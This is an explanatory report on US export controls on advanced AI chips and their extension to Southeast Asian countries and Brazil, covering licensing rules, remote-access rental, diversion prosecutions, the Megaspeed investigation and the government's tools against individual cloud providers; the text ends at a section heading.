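# Extending Chip Export Restrictions to Third Countries After Violations by Their Cloud Providers

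## How AI chip export controls work and how they reach other countries

When a government blocks exports of its AI chips to one country, cloud companies in another country may still supply the blocked country with the chips or access to them. The government can act against those companies or require a licence for chip exports to any buyer in the country where they operate. In November 2026, the United States chose country-wide licensing for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

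In this report, the controlling state is the state whose export law governs the chips, mainly the United States. A third country, such as Malaysia, is neither the controlling state nor the target of the original restriction, which is chiefly China. A provider is a company that owns or runs data centres and rents out computing power. A provider-level action is a penalty or restriction on a named provider. A country-wide restriction is a licence requirement that covers a destination whoever the buyer is, usually with some exceptions.

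### Why the United States controls the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civil and military uses. Its controls on advanced AI chips began with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), and it revised them in a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

BIS gave its current reasons for the controls in its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Large amounts of computing power can train and run models that support military and intelligence work, and BIS lists weapons development, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation among the uses it fears. The rule says "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" because an executive order changed the official term. On this reasoning, the goal is to deny computing power,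 and chips are the part of it that customs officers can stop. Third countries matter so much because a Chinese engineer gets much the same computing power from a chip in southern Malaysia as from one in Shenzhen.

The rules are in the Export Administration Regulations. Under these regulations, only the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether an item is covered and which licence requirements apply. BIS may also investigate abroad, check a buyer before granting a licence and inspect goods after delivery. Its officials must follow local law as far as possible when they do so, which makes inspections much easier if the government of the third country where the provider operates is willing to help.

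A licence requirement obliges an exporter to apply to BIS and wait for approval before shipping. BIS decides applications under a separate review policy, which it can change while leaving the requirement in place. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. Exporters still needed a licence, and only their chances of approval changed. Applications to send firearms or spacecraft parts to China, by contrast, face a flat policy of denial, according to *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the online edition of the regulations. A country-wide restriction can therefore amount to anything from a paperwork delay to a near-embargo, depending on how BIS treats applications.

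### How US law follows a chip abroad

Many advanced AI chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, has relied on a Taiwanese manufacturer to make them, and other firms build them into servers in several countries. US law still applies to these chips under rules that BIS sets out in *Part 734* of its regulations.

Goods of US origin stay under US export regulations wherever they are. Foreign-made goods also fall under them if controlled American parts exceed a set share of their value, generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for goods going to a few destinations such as Iran and Cuba. For some items, any amount of controlled American parts is enough.

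For AI chips the foreign direct product rule matters more, because it covers goods that may contain no American parts. It works by two tests:

- **The product.** The item must belong to a listed category, chiefly 3A090 for advanced chips or 4A090 for computers that contain them. It must also be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant where the plant itself, or some essential piece of its equipment, is such a product. Testing equipment counts as essential.
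- **The destination.** The maker or seller must know that the item is going to "any location worldwide", which excludes nothing.

Leading-edge chipmaking depends heavily on American design software and machinery, so US law covers a chip that a Taiwanese factory ships straight to Malaysia, even if the chip never enters the United States. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the November 2026 rule kept this worldwide reach.

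BIS can require a licence for any transaction involving a chip that falls under the regulations, including later ones, though not every transaction needs one. Shipping the chip out of the United States is an export, and sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport. A change of user or use within one country is an in-country transfer, even if the chip does not move. BIS treats an item passing through a third country as going to its final destination.

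If a Malaysian company lawfully buys servers and sends them on to Shenzhen, the second shipment is a reexport to China and needs a licence. Shipping without one is diversion, which means moving a controlled item to a destination, user or use that BIS has not authorised. The United States has jurisdiction over the servers throughout. For Malaysia or any other third country, it must decide whether to step in at the unlawful reexport or earlier, at the lawful purchase.

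These definitions left a large gap because they cover only things that move, change hands or change use. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia by remote access sends in data and gets back results over a network, while the hardware stays where it was. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity this way fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed the position in 2014. The law firm Wiley recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), and concludes that before November 2026 US controls did not stop a data centre from remotely serving customers in places to which it could not have shipped the chips without a licence. How far that protects past deals is open to argument, because BIS made assertions in the November rule about the legal status of earlier data-centre arrangements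 with Chinese customers, and Morrison Foerster calls those assertions contestable.

### Destination, end user and end use

A licence requirement needs something to trigger it, and in US law the trigger can be a place, a person or a purpose.

A **destination control** depends on where the item is going. An advanced chip bound for a data centre in Shenzhen needs a licence because Shenzhen is in China, regardless of who ordered it, so the exporter has to know little more than the delivery address.

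An **end-user control** depends on who receives the item. An exporter could sell the same chip to an ordinary Japanese firm without a licence, but would need one to sell it to the Japanese subsidiary of a Beijing company because of the subsidiary's parent. The Entity List, on which BIS names particular foreign parties, is also an end-user control. Under end-user controls, the exporter has to find out who owns the customer, which the customer may have tried to hide.

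An **end-use control** depends on what the item will be used for. For example, exporting chips to a Finnish company's data centre in Finland doesn't require a licence because of the location or the ownership. But under the November 2026 rule, the exporter needs one if it knows that the data centre will rent a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by choosing not to ask. This is the hardest of the three controls to apply, because the exporter has to judge what its customer will do after the sale, and for whom.

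Most of the argument over third countries is about how these controls fail. A destination control, such as a country-wide restriction, is simple to administer, but it affects honest buyers as well as dishonest ones, and a smuggler can evade it by giving an address in a neighbouring country. End-user and end-use controls leave most lawful trade alone, but they rely on information about ownership and customers, much of which is held by people who might want to evade the controls. Action against an individual provider usually takes the form of an end-user control, so it has the same weakness.

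Actual rules mix these types of control. The part of the November 2026 rule that covers the five countries (the "five-country rule") is a destination control with an end-user exception for companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is.

### Country Group D:5, the headquarters test and TPP

Chip rules usually refer to China through Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. BIS takes the names from State Department notices and publishes them in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*. If the two lists differ, the State Department's prevails. The group includes Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Venezuela and China, which for export-control purposes includes Hong Kong. It does not include Macau, so chip rules normally say "Country Group D:5 or Macau". Group D as a whole covers countries that raise security or proliferation concerns.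 None of the five countries in the November 2026 rule is in any part of Group D, so BIS had to name them individually.

Under the headquarters test, a buyer needs a licence if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. BIS introduced this test for advanced chips on 17 November 2023. When BIS stopped enforcing a later, wider rule in May 2025, some exporters wondered whether the test had lapsed too. In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, BIS said the test still applied.

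To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS mainly uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The technical notes to entry 3A090 give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Datasheets count each one as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is why the formula has a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working on. The final figure is the sum over all the chip's processing units, at whichever bit length gives the highest value.

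Nvidia's H200, for example, has a peak rate of about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to its datasheet. This excludes a shortcut for data that is mostly zeros, which the formula ignores. The datasheet figure already includes the formula's factor of 2, so the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. On 16-bit numbers the chip runs half as fast, so its TPP is the same. The formula multiplies by bit length so that a chip does not score higher merely for working with less precise numbers. The H200's TPP is more than three times the main threshold in entry 3A090, which is 4,800. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

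The values for a group of chips are added together, according to the copy of the licence-application rules on CustomsMobile, so BIS can use the total to state the size of a whole data centre. Morrison Foerster says the remote-access control in the November 2026 rule applies above a total of 12,000,000. Passing that total would take 758 H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. With B200s, 42 such servers would be enough.

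### The provider's business and its growth in Southeast Asia

Several companies are often involved in renting out computing power. One provides the building, electricity and cooling. Another rents space in the building, an arrangement called colocation, and installs servers it has bought. The customer who rents the servers may be a third company in a different country, and may rent them out again.

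In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026) puts colocation, in which operators rent space to other companies, at 84 per cent of Southeast Asia's data centres and self-built sites at 16 per cent. In the United States, where the largest cloud companies build for themselves, self-built sites made up 48 per cent of live capacity in June 2026. The owners in Southeast Asia are American private equity firms, regional conglomerates and platforms with Chinese links. Colocation complicates export control because a server's shipping papers show a delivery address and a buyer but need not name the company that will use the chips.

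*US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) attributes the region's appeal for data centres partly to its land, electricity and fast-growing digital markets. It also cites the governments' professed neutrality and their eagerness to do business with both Washington and Beijing. Singapore was the early hub, but it is short of land and power and held back new data centres from 2019 to 2022. Much of the demand moved across the strait to Johor, in southern Malaysia, and some to the nearby Indonesian island of Batam.

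US export controls added to the demand for rented computing power in Southeast Asia, because Chinese companies could not easily get the latest American chips at home but could rent them there. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that computing power rented abroad makes up 23 per cent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 per cent in 2027. About two-thirds of that overseas rental demand goes to Southeast Asia.

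Malaysia has drawn nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Investment in data centres and cloud computing there reached 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Across the region, data-centre projects have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans (loans that several banks make jointly) since 2023, by Garcia Herrero's count. Investment totals are only a rough guide to how many chips are running, because some of the money is for sites that have not opened yet.

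Nobody publishes data on how much of the capacity serves Chinese companies. Garcia Herrero's base estimate, from known owners and tenants, is that 32 per cent of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a link to China. The figure would be 63 per cent if every unknown tenant were Chinese, so the tenants of roughly a third of the market are unidentified. A link to China is not a sign of wrongdoing, because BIS had for years treated renting computing power as outside its rules. Malaysia and Thailand have the highest shares of linked capacity, at more than 45 per cent each. Two operators, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35 per cent of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators, and they are linked to China mainly through one customer, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

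## What cloud providers in third countries have been found doing

Politicians and newspapers use "smuggling" for almost any way a Chinese company gets to use American AI chips. The term covers three kinds of conduct that US law treated quite differently before November 2026. Diversion means sending servers on to China without a licence. In a sale to a Chinese-owned subsidiary, a company with a Chinese parent owns the chips but keeps them in a country such as Singapore or Malaysia. In a rental, a Chinese customer pays to use chips over a network, and the provider that owns them has no Chinese parent.

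| Conduct | Who holds the chips | Where they are | Licence needed before November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | A party in China | China | Yes |
| Sale to a Chinese-owned subsidiary | A company with a Chinese parent | Third country | Yes, from 17 November 2023 |
| Rental | A provider with no Chinese parent | Third country | No, apart from some military and weapons uses |

### The legal position before November 2026

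The law on diversion was clear, and arguments about it are arguments about facts: where the servers went, and who knew.

The law on sales was unclear for about a year. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration scheme for licensing advanced chips worldwide, had absorbed the headquarters test for the most powerful chips. The decision in May 2025 not to enforce the rule left that test in doubt until the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its guidance on 31 May 2026.

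Under that guidance, anyone who sold Nvidia servers to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company in September 2025 needed a licence, though BIS had not yet spelled this out. BIS let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using, storing and servicing chips already in place until further notice, provided they otherwise complied with the regulations. The servers could therefore stay where they were even if their sale had broken the law. BIS also pointed companies to its voluntary disclosure procedure.

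Rental was outside the rules under the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 because BIS did not consider it an export. BIS reasoned similarly about software. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS saw no export when foreign users ran a program on an American server, so long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. But in May 2025 BIS warned that exporters might need a licence to supply a foreign provider if they knew it would train models for Chinese military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction purposes. Ordinary commercial rental remained uncontrolled until the November 2026 rule.

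As a result, the law could treat two nearly identical arrangements differently. A rack of servers in Johor needed no licence if a Malaysian company owned it and rented it to Alibaba, but it needed one if Alibaba's local subsidiary bought it, even though the same engineers in Hangzhou might use it for the same work.

### Rental in Indonesia and Malaysia

The best-documented rental is in Indonesia. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, a telecoms company, had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 servers for about $100 million. The racks held about 2,300 Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest generation. The seller was Aivres, a Californian server maker about one-third owned by the Chinese company Inspur. The racks went to a data centre in Jakarta for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai company that develops AI for finance and drug research.

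US law at the time allowed the deal as reported, even though Inspur had been on the Entity List since 2023. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, an American company, and the listing of Inspur, a minority shareholder, did not bar Aivres from buying them. Aivres then sold them to an Indonesian operator. INF Tech only rented the chips, which required no licence unless the work served military-intelligence or weapons ends. These facts are a newspaper's findings, and no court has tested them.

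A Malaysian case from the same year is less settled. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the account (Fortune, 2025). Carrying data to a rented server does not export chips, and neither does sending it by cable. The legality depends on who owned the servers: the arrangement was a lawful rental if a Malaysian company did, but the seller needed a licence if the engineers' employer had bought them through a local subsidiary.

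World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a repost of a New York Times investigation, similarly distinguishes the large data centres that Chinese companies have built in Southeast Asia, which it places in a "legal gray area", from the illegal networks that move blocked chips into China. A data centre's legality is more doubtful when a Chinese company owns it than when the company is a tenant, because ownership brings in the headquarters test.

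### Diversion cases in the courts

Singapore's prosecution is the main one by a host government. In February 2025, it charged three men with fraud (Lim, 2025, *Singapore charges three with fraud in cases reportedly linked to smuggling*). The transactions came to about US$390 million. Prosecutors allege that the men deceived server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment, which went from Singapore to Malaysia. Washington's main concern is whether the equipment was then sent on from Malaysia, but prosecutors can prove fraud without establishing this.

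Press reports tied the case to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, but K. Shanmugam, the minister responsible, did not. He said that the investigation had begun with an anonymous tip-off, that no foreign state had asked for it, and that it was independent of US export controls, according to Fortune (2025). This fits Singapore's general position, described in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), that the government does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but does pursue fraud and dishonesty under its own law. In November 2026, AsiaOne reported that four people had been charged and that the investigation was continuing. The claim that these servers reached China was still an allegation after more than twenty months.

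The largest American case concerns servers made by Supermicro, a Californian company. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with it, including a co-founder. The prosecutors allege that the three steered servers to a company in Southeast Asia that posed as the final user. They say this company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. They also accuse the defendants of misleading people who came to check the equipment. They did not charge Supermicro itself.

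If the allegations hold, this case comes closest to that of a foreign company buying chips lawfully and then passing them on. It also shows the limits of inspections when the inspected firm arranges what the inspectors see. In December 2024, The Information reported that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to audit their Southeast Asian customers and confirm that they still had the servers they had bought.

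Other prosecutions concern traders who only routed chips through a third country. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people in Florida over shipments through Malaysia and Thailand. It alleged that 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips had reached China, and that agents had stopped two later shipments of more powerful models. This is the clearest public case involving Thailand, but the accused traded through a company in Florida, and the charges did not depend on the conduct of any Thai or Malaysian data centre. This matters for policy because there is no local provider to punish when the goods only pass through a warehouse.

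Most of what has been proven, rather than only alleged, comes from guilty pleas by traders of this sort. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner admitted in 2025 to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. In all, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants charged in six investigations since January 2025, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars.

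Brazil is the exception, since no comparable case against a Brazilian provider has come to light. The publicly announced plan for a very large data centre for TikTok in the state of Ceará is evidence of Chinese demand for computing power, but not of diversion.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the most important case and the hardest to classify, because investigators have had reason to suspect it of more than one kind of misconduct. It began as part of a Chinese gaming business, took its present name in March 2023, and in under three years became the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. AsiaOne reported from the company's filings that its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and that its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*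 (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed has seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets and that its registered office showed no signs of activity when reporters visited in October 2025.

Estimates of Megaspeed's dealings in Nvidia hardware have grown from $2 billion to $13.3 billion, but the two figures measure different things. The smaller, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, is an estimate of what Megaspeed spent on chips. The larger comes from Reuters, which added up 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. That total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*. About $300 million of it consists of agreements between Megaspeed's own Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries, according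 to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The total therefore can't be divided by the price of a chip to estimate how many chips Megaspeed bought.

#### Did the chips go to China?

Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the company imported billions of dollars' worth of chips that do not appear to match what is running in its known data centres. This mismatch is the basis for the suspicion of diversion. It justifies further investigation, but it could have innocent explanations, such as chips in storage, sites still under construction, or data centres that Megaspeed had not disclosed. Outsiders would find it hard to account for the missing chips, because single chips are difficult to trace once a manufacturer has built them into complete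 servers.

Reuters found nothing in the internal records to show that hardware reached China, and could not establish which deals went through or whether anyone had obtained the necessary licences. Separately, the New York Times traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to firms with ties to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full count, with serial numbers and locations, would be better evidence than anything now public, though it would be more credible if someone other than Megaspeed had commissioned it.

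#### Is the company Chinese?

American investigators have also asked whether Megaspeed, which is registered in Singapore, is Chinese in practice. If it is, every sale of advanced chips to it since November 2023 needed a licence, even if none of the chips left the region.

On paper, Megaspeed passes the headquarters test. AsiaOne reports that its sole owner is Swiftdata, a Singapore company dating from October 2023, and that the two companies' only listed officers are the same two Singapore citizens. But the paper record is a poor guide to who was in charge. According to press accounts, Alice Huang stepped down as managing director in late 2023, after eight months. Yet the Commerce and Justice departments describe her as chief executive when American agents interviewed her in June 2025, and Megaspeed has said she left in August 2025. A supplier who had checked the Singapore register would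 have found a local company with a local owner and local directors, and might not have investigated further.

#### What was Alibaba buying?

According to the records, Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, had a deal for computing power from Megaspeed that runs to March 2028. In this type of deal, the customer uses chips in data centres abroad without buying them, so it counts as rental.

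Two entries from March 2025 record deposits that may have covered roughly the full price of the equipment. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules, and the other is a deposit of $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both come to about $3.45 million a unit, close to the little over $3 million that Indosat reportedly paid for each of its 72-chip racks. If the units were racks of that kind, the two entries cover about 76,000 chips, and Alibaba's subsidiary was putting up roughly what it would have cost to buy them. This is an inference from prices, and no investigator has published such a finding. But it would help explain how a company whose cash-flow statement shows only $844,555 going into investment in 2024 could order billions of dollars' worth of equipment.

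If Megaspeed owned the racks and Apex rented time on them, US rules did not cover the rental in March 2025. If Apex was in substance the buyer, the sale needed a licence because Apex's parent is in Hangzhou. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips, but that does not address whether Apex was in substance the buyer.

Another agreement, worth $1.1 billion, was to add 44,820 petaflops of capacity by the end of February 2026 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). Even if that figure assumes four-bit numbers and includes the speedup from skipping zeros in the data, it comes to about 90 million TPP, well above the 12 million threshold in the November 2026 control on rental. But Stanciuc reports that the records do not name the end users or show whether Chinese companies used the capacity remotely.

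#### The investigations so far

A joint statement by the Departments of Justice and Commerce gives the official timeline. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean law enforcement officers. Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore's police said in October 2025 that they were investigating possible breaches of Singaporean law.

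BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS did not assert that any diversion had taken place. As of 1 December 2026 there were no public charges, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). BIS made its finding of risk about two years after the inquiry into Megaspeed began. Alibaba's subsidiary made its two deposits during those two years, before Nvidia stopped selling.

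Congress is now asking whether the delay had an improper cause. The immediate prompt was reports about a personal relationship between Alice Huang and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Three Republican committee chairmen wrote to Nvidia and Commerce officials on 12 November to request their appearance, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that House Democrats opened their own inquiry a week later into whether Nvidia had influenced the investigation. They had some grounds for asking, since the New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025 and said that a senior Commerce official had given permission. Commerce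 says it acted "strictly by the book". The House has scheduled closed questioning of Jensen Huang for December 2026.

### How many chips reach China

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so every total is an estimate. The usual starting point is *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report by Grunewald and Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimate is based on reported deals and other indirect evidence, with no customs records to check it against. The range is more informative than the median, which people often quote alone, because smuggling at the low end would be a nuisance, while at the high end it could supply several of the world's largest data centres.

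Later evidence suggests the bottom of the range is too low, at least for 2025. The prices in the Indosat and Megaspeed deals work out to $43,000 to $48,000 a chip, including the rest of the server. At about $45,000 a chip, the $510 million of Supermicro servers in the New York indictment would hold some 11,000 chips. If the prosecutors are right, a single network moved more chips in a few weeks than the lowest estimate for all of 2024. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had entered China in three months. At the same price, that is about 22,000 chips, or nearly 90,000 a year if the pace held. The numbers would be lower if black-market buyers paid a premium. These conversions are rough, because older chips cost less and the mix is unknown. They suggest a trade in the high tens of thousands of chips a year or more, which is compatible with the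 2024 median but does not confirm it.

Experts told the New York Times that "perhaps hundreds of thousands" of chips had been smuggled into China. They seem to have meant the trade as a whole rather than a single year, so their figure cannot be used as a later annual estimate.

Sales booked in Singapore greatly overstate the diversion of Nvidia chips to China, though many people have used them to measure it. Singapore became Nvidia's second-largest source of revenue in 2024, but Nvidia said that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices and that shipments there made up less than 2 per cent of its revenue in the 2025 financial year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*. Billing data records who paid and from where, but not where the servers are. The small share shipped to Singapore also does not rule out diversion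 from Malaysia or other places the goods went.

All these estimates cover only diverted chips. They exclude chips that Chinese-owned subsidiaries bought and kept abroad, for which there is no good public figure, and rentals, which supply a substantial share of China's computing power. Much of what the United States set out to stop in Southeast Asia that November had therefore been lawful when the providers did it.

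## Acting against a single provider

The US government has six main ways to act against a single company, ranging in severity from one that affects one sale to one that can send managers to prison.

| Instrument | Who decides | What the government must show | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to an exporter | A senior BIS official | Reasonable cause for concern about the buyer, or an unacceptable risk of evasion | No fixed end |
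| Unverified List | BIS | That it could not complete an inspection | The company passes an inspection |
| Temporary denial order | The Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement | That a violation is likely | After 180 days, unless renewed |
| Entity List | A committee of four or five departments | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | A unanimous vote to remove |
| Civil penalty or denial order | BIS, by settlement or after a hearing | That a violation probably happened | Payment, or the order expires |
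| Criminal prosecution | The Justice Department and a court | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Acquittal, or the end of the sentence |

The order of severity is only approximate. A letter can block a sale outright, for example, while the Unverified List mostly adds paperwork.

### Letters to exporters

The fastest instrument is an "is informed" letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells a seller such as Nvidia that it needs a licence to ship certain goods to a certain buyer. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* allows this if BIS has reasonable cause to think the buyer is a security risk, or sees an unacceptable risk that the buyer is a front for a company already on the Entity List. For a security risk, either of two senior officials can authorise the notice, and they can give it orally if a written version follows within two working days.

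BIS gave itself the wider version of this power in September 2022. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes it as a way to impose a licence requirement at once, without waiting for other departments to agree. But a letter binds only the company that receives it. If BIS writes to Nvidia about a Malaysian provider, a server maker in Taiwan with Nvidia chips in stock can still sell to that provider until the server maker gets a letter too. BIS does not routinely publish these letters, so outsiders usually learn of one only when the recipient discloses it.

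### The Unverified List and refused inspections

BIS puts a buyer on the Unverified List when an inspection fails and the agency cannot tell whether the buyer is honest. The eCFR's *§ 744.15 Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)* gives three examples of such failures: the company cannot show what became of the goods, the inspectors cannot find the company, or the host government will not let them in. A provider that had imported servers and could not produce them would fit the first example. In such cases BIS may not know enough to justify adding the company to the Entity List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Removals From the Unverified List* (2024).

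Companies on the Unverified List can still buy, but exporters can no longer supply them under licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without an individual licence. For sales that need no licence, exporters must first get a signed statement from the buyer. The buyer must name the final user and country, promise not to pass the goods on unlawfully, and agree to inspections of anything it bought in the past five years. A smuggler might well sign, but BIS could also charge it with making a false statement. A company normally has to pass the inspection to get off the list, though BIS may accept other proof if the company's government is blocking one.

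In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy of restricting companies whose governments block inspections. If an inspection has not taken place within 60 days of the request, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the host government is still preventing the inspection 60 days after that listing, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Entity List. Akin Gump calculates that a company could go from no restrictions to the Entity List in little more than four months, even if it had refused nothing itself. Matthew Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement at BIS, told reporters that the Entity List would follow "if the delay is extreme enough", according to Export Compliance Daily (2022).

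All 31 companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put on the Unverified List that day were Chinese. But the first companies it moved to the Entity List under the policy were nine Russian ones that December, according to LexBlog. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022) gives the Russian government's obstruction as the reason.

Each of these listings names a company but puts pressure on the host government, because its refusal to allow inspections can lead to the listing of every company that BIS asks to inspect. Of the six instruments, this use of the Unverified List comes closest to a country-wide restriction. It has little force where the host government cooperates, as Singapore did over Megaspeed. That case was still unresolved long after the joint visit to the company's premises, so access for inspectors does not guarantee a quick answer.

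### Temporary denial orders

A temporary denial order is an emergency measure that the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement issues at BIS's request, without first giving the company a hearing. Under the eCFR's *§ 766.24 Temporary denials*, the order must be necessary to prevent an "imminent violation". A violation can be imminent because it is close in time or because it is likely. BIS can therefore rely on past conduct if it was significant, deliberate, covert or likely to happen again. BIS could probably obtain an order against a network that had once sent servers to China under false papers, even if it did not know when the next shipment would leave.

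A temporary denial order can remove any or all of a company's export privileges, and it can extend to related companies and people. It lasts up to 180 days, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can request renewal any number of times, and for up to a year at a time if the violations form a pattern. BIS first issued a 180-day order against Mahan Airways, an Iranian airline, in March 2008, and was still renewing it in 2024. A company can appeal to an administrative law judge, who has ten working days to recommend a decision. The order stays in force during the appeal.

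### The Entity List

BIS can add a foreign company to the Entity List if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has acted, or poses a significant risk of acting, against US national security or foreign policy interests. The US Supreme Court used the phrase "specific and articulable facts" in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), which let police officers stop and frisk people on less evidence than an arrest requires.

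To act against a cloud provider, officials must be able to point to specific facts, such as servers missing from their declared address or a false statement about the final user. They don't have to show that any chips reached China. BIS relied on risk alone when it listed Megaspeed and six other companies in November 2026.

BIS can add a company to the Entity List for activities "contrary to the national security or foreign policy interests of the United States", even if those activities are legal. So it could have tried to list a provider for renting chips to Chinese customers when the rental needed no licence, though it could not have fined or prosecuted the provider for the same deal. The Entity List is therefore the natural tool for much of what happened in Southeast Asia, which makes it more surprising that BIS took so long to use it there.

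The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the State, Defense and Energy departments are members, with the Treasury joining where appropriate. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member can propose a company, and the committee must vote within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal unless all members agree to wait. A majority is enough to add a company. A department that loses the vote can appeal to two higher committees and then to the president.

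A listing can take effect quickly after the vote. There is no public consultation, and the listing of the seven companies applied from the day BIS filed it, as 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026) reports. Officials take longer to collect the facts and decide whether to act on them before the vote, which took about two years in Megaspeed's case.

Removing a company from the list is harder than adding one because the committee's vote for removal must be unanimous. One department can therefore block a removal unless another escalates the dispute. A Bureau of Industry and Security rule (2008) gave listed companies an explicit right to ask for removal. The company has to persuade the committee that it has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it, or that it is no longer a risk. The committee votes on the same 30-day timetable, and the company cannot appeal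 under the export regulations. The committee also reviews the whole list every year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

The government can still grant relief quickly when it wants to. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reported that BIS allowed Arrow Electronics, an American components distributor, to resume normal business after ten days.

### How far a listing reaches

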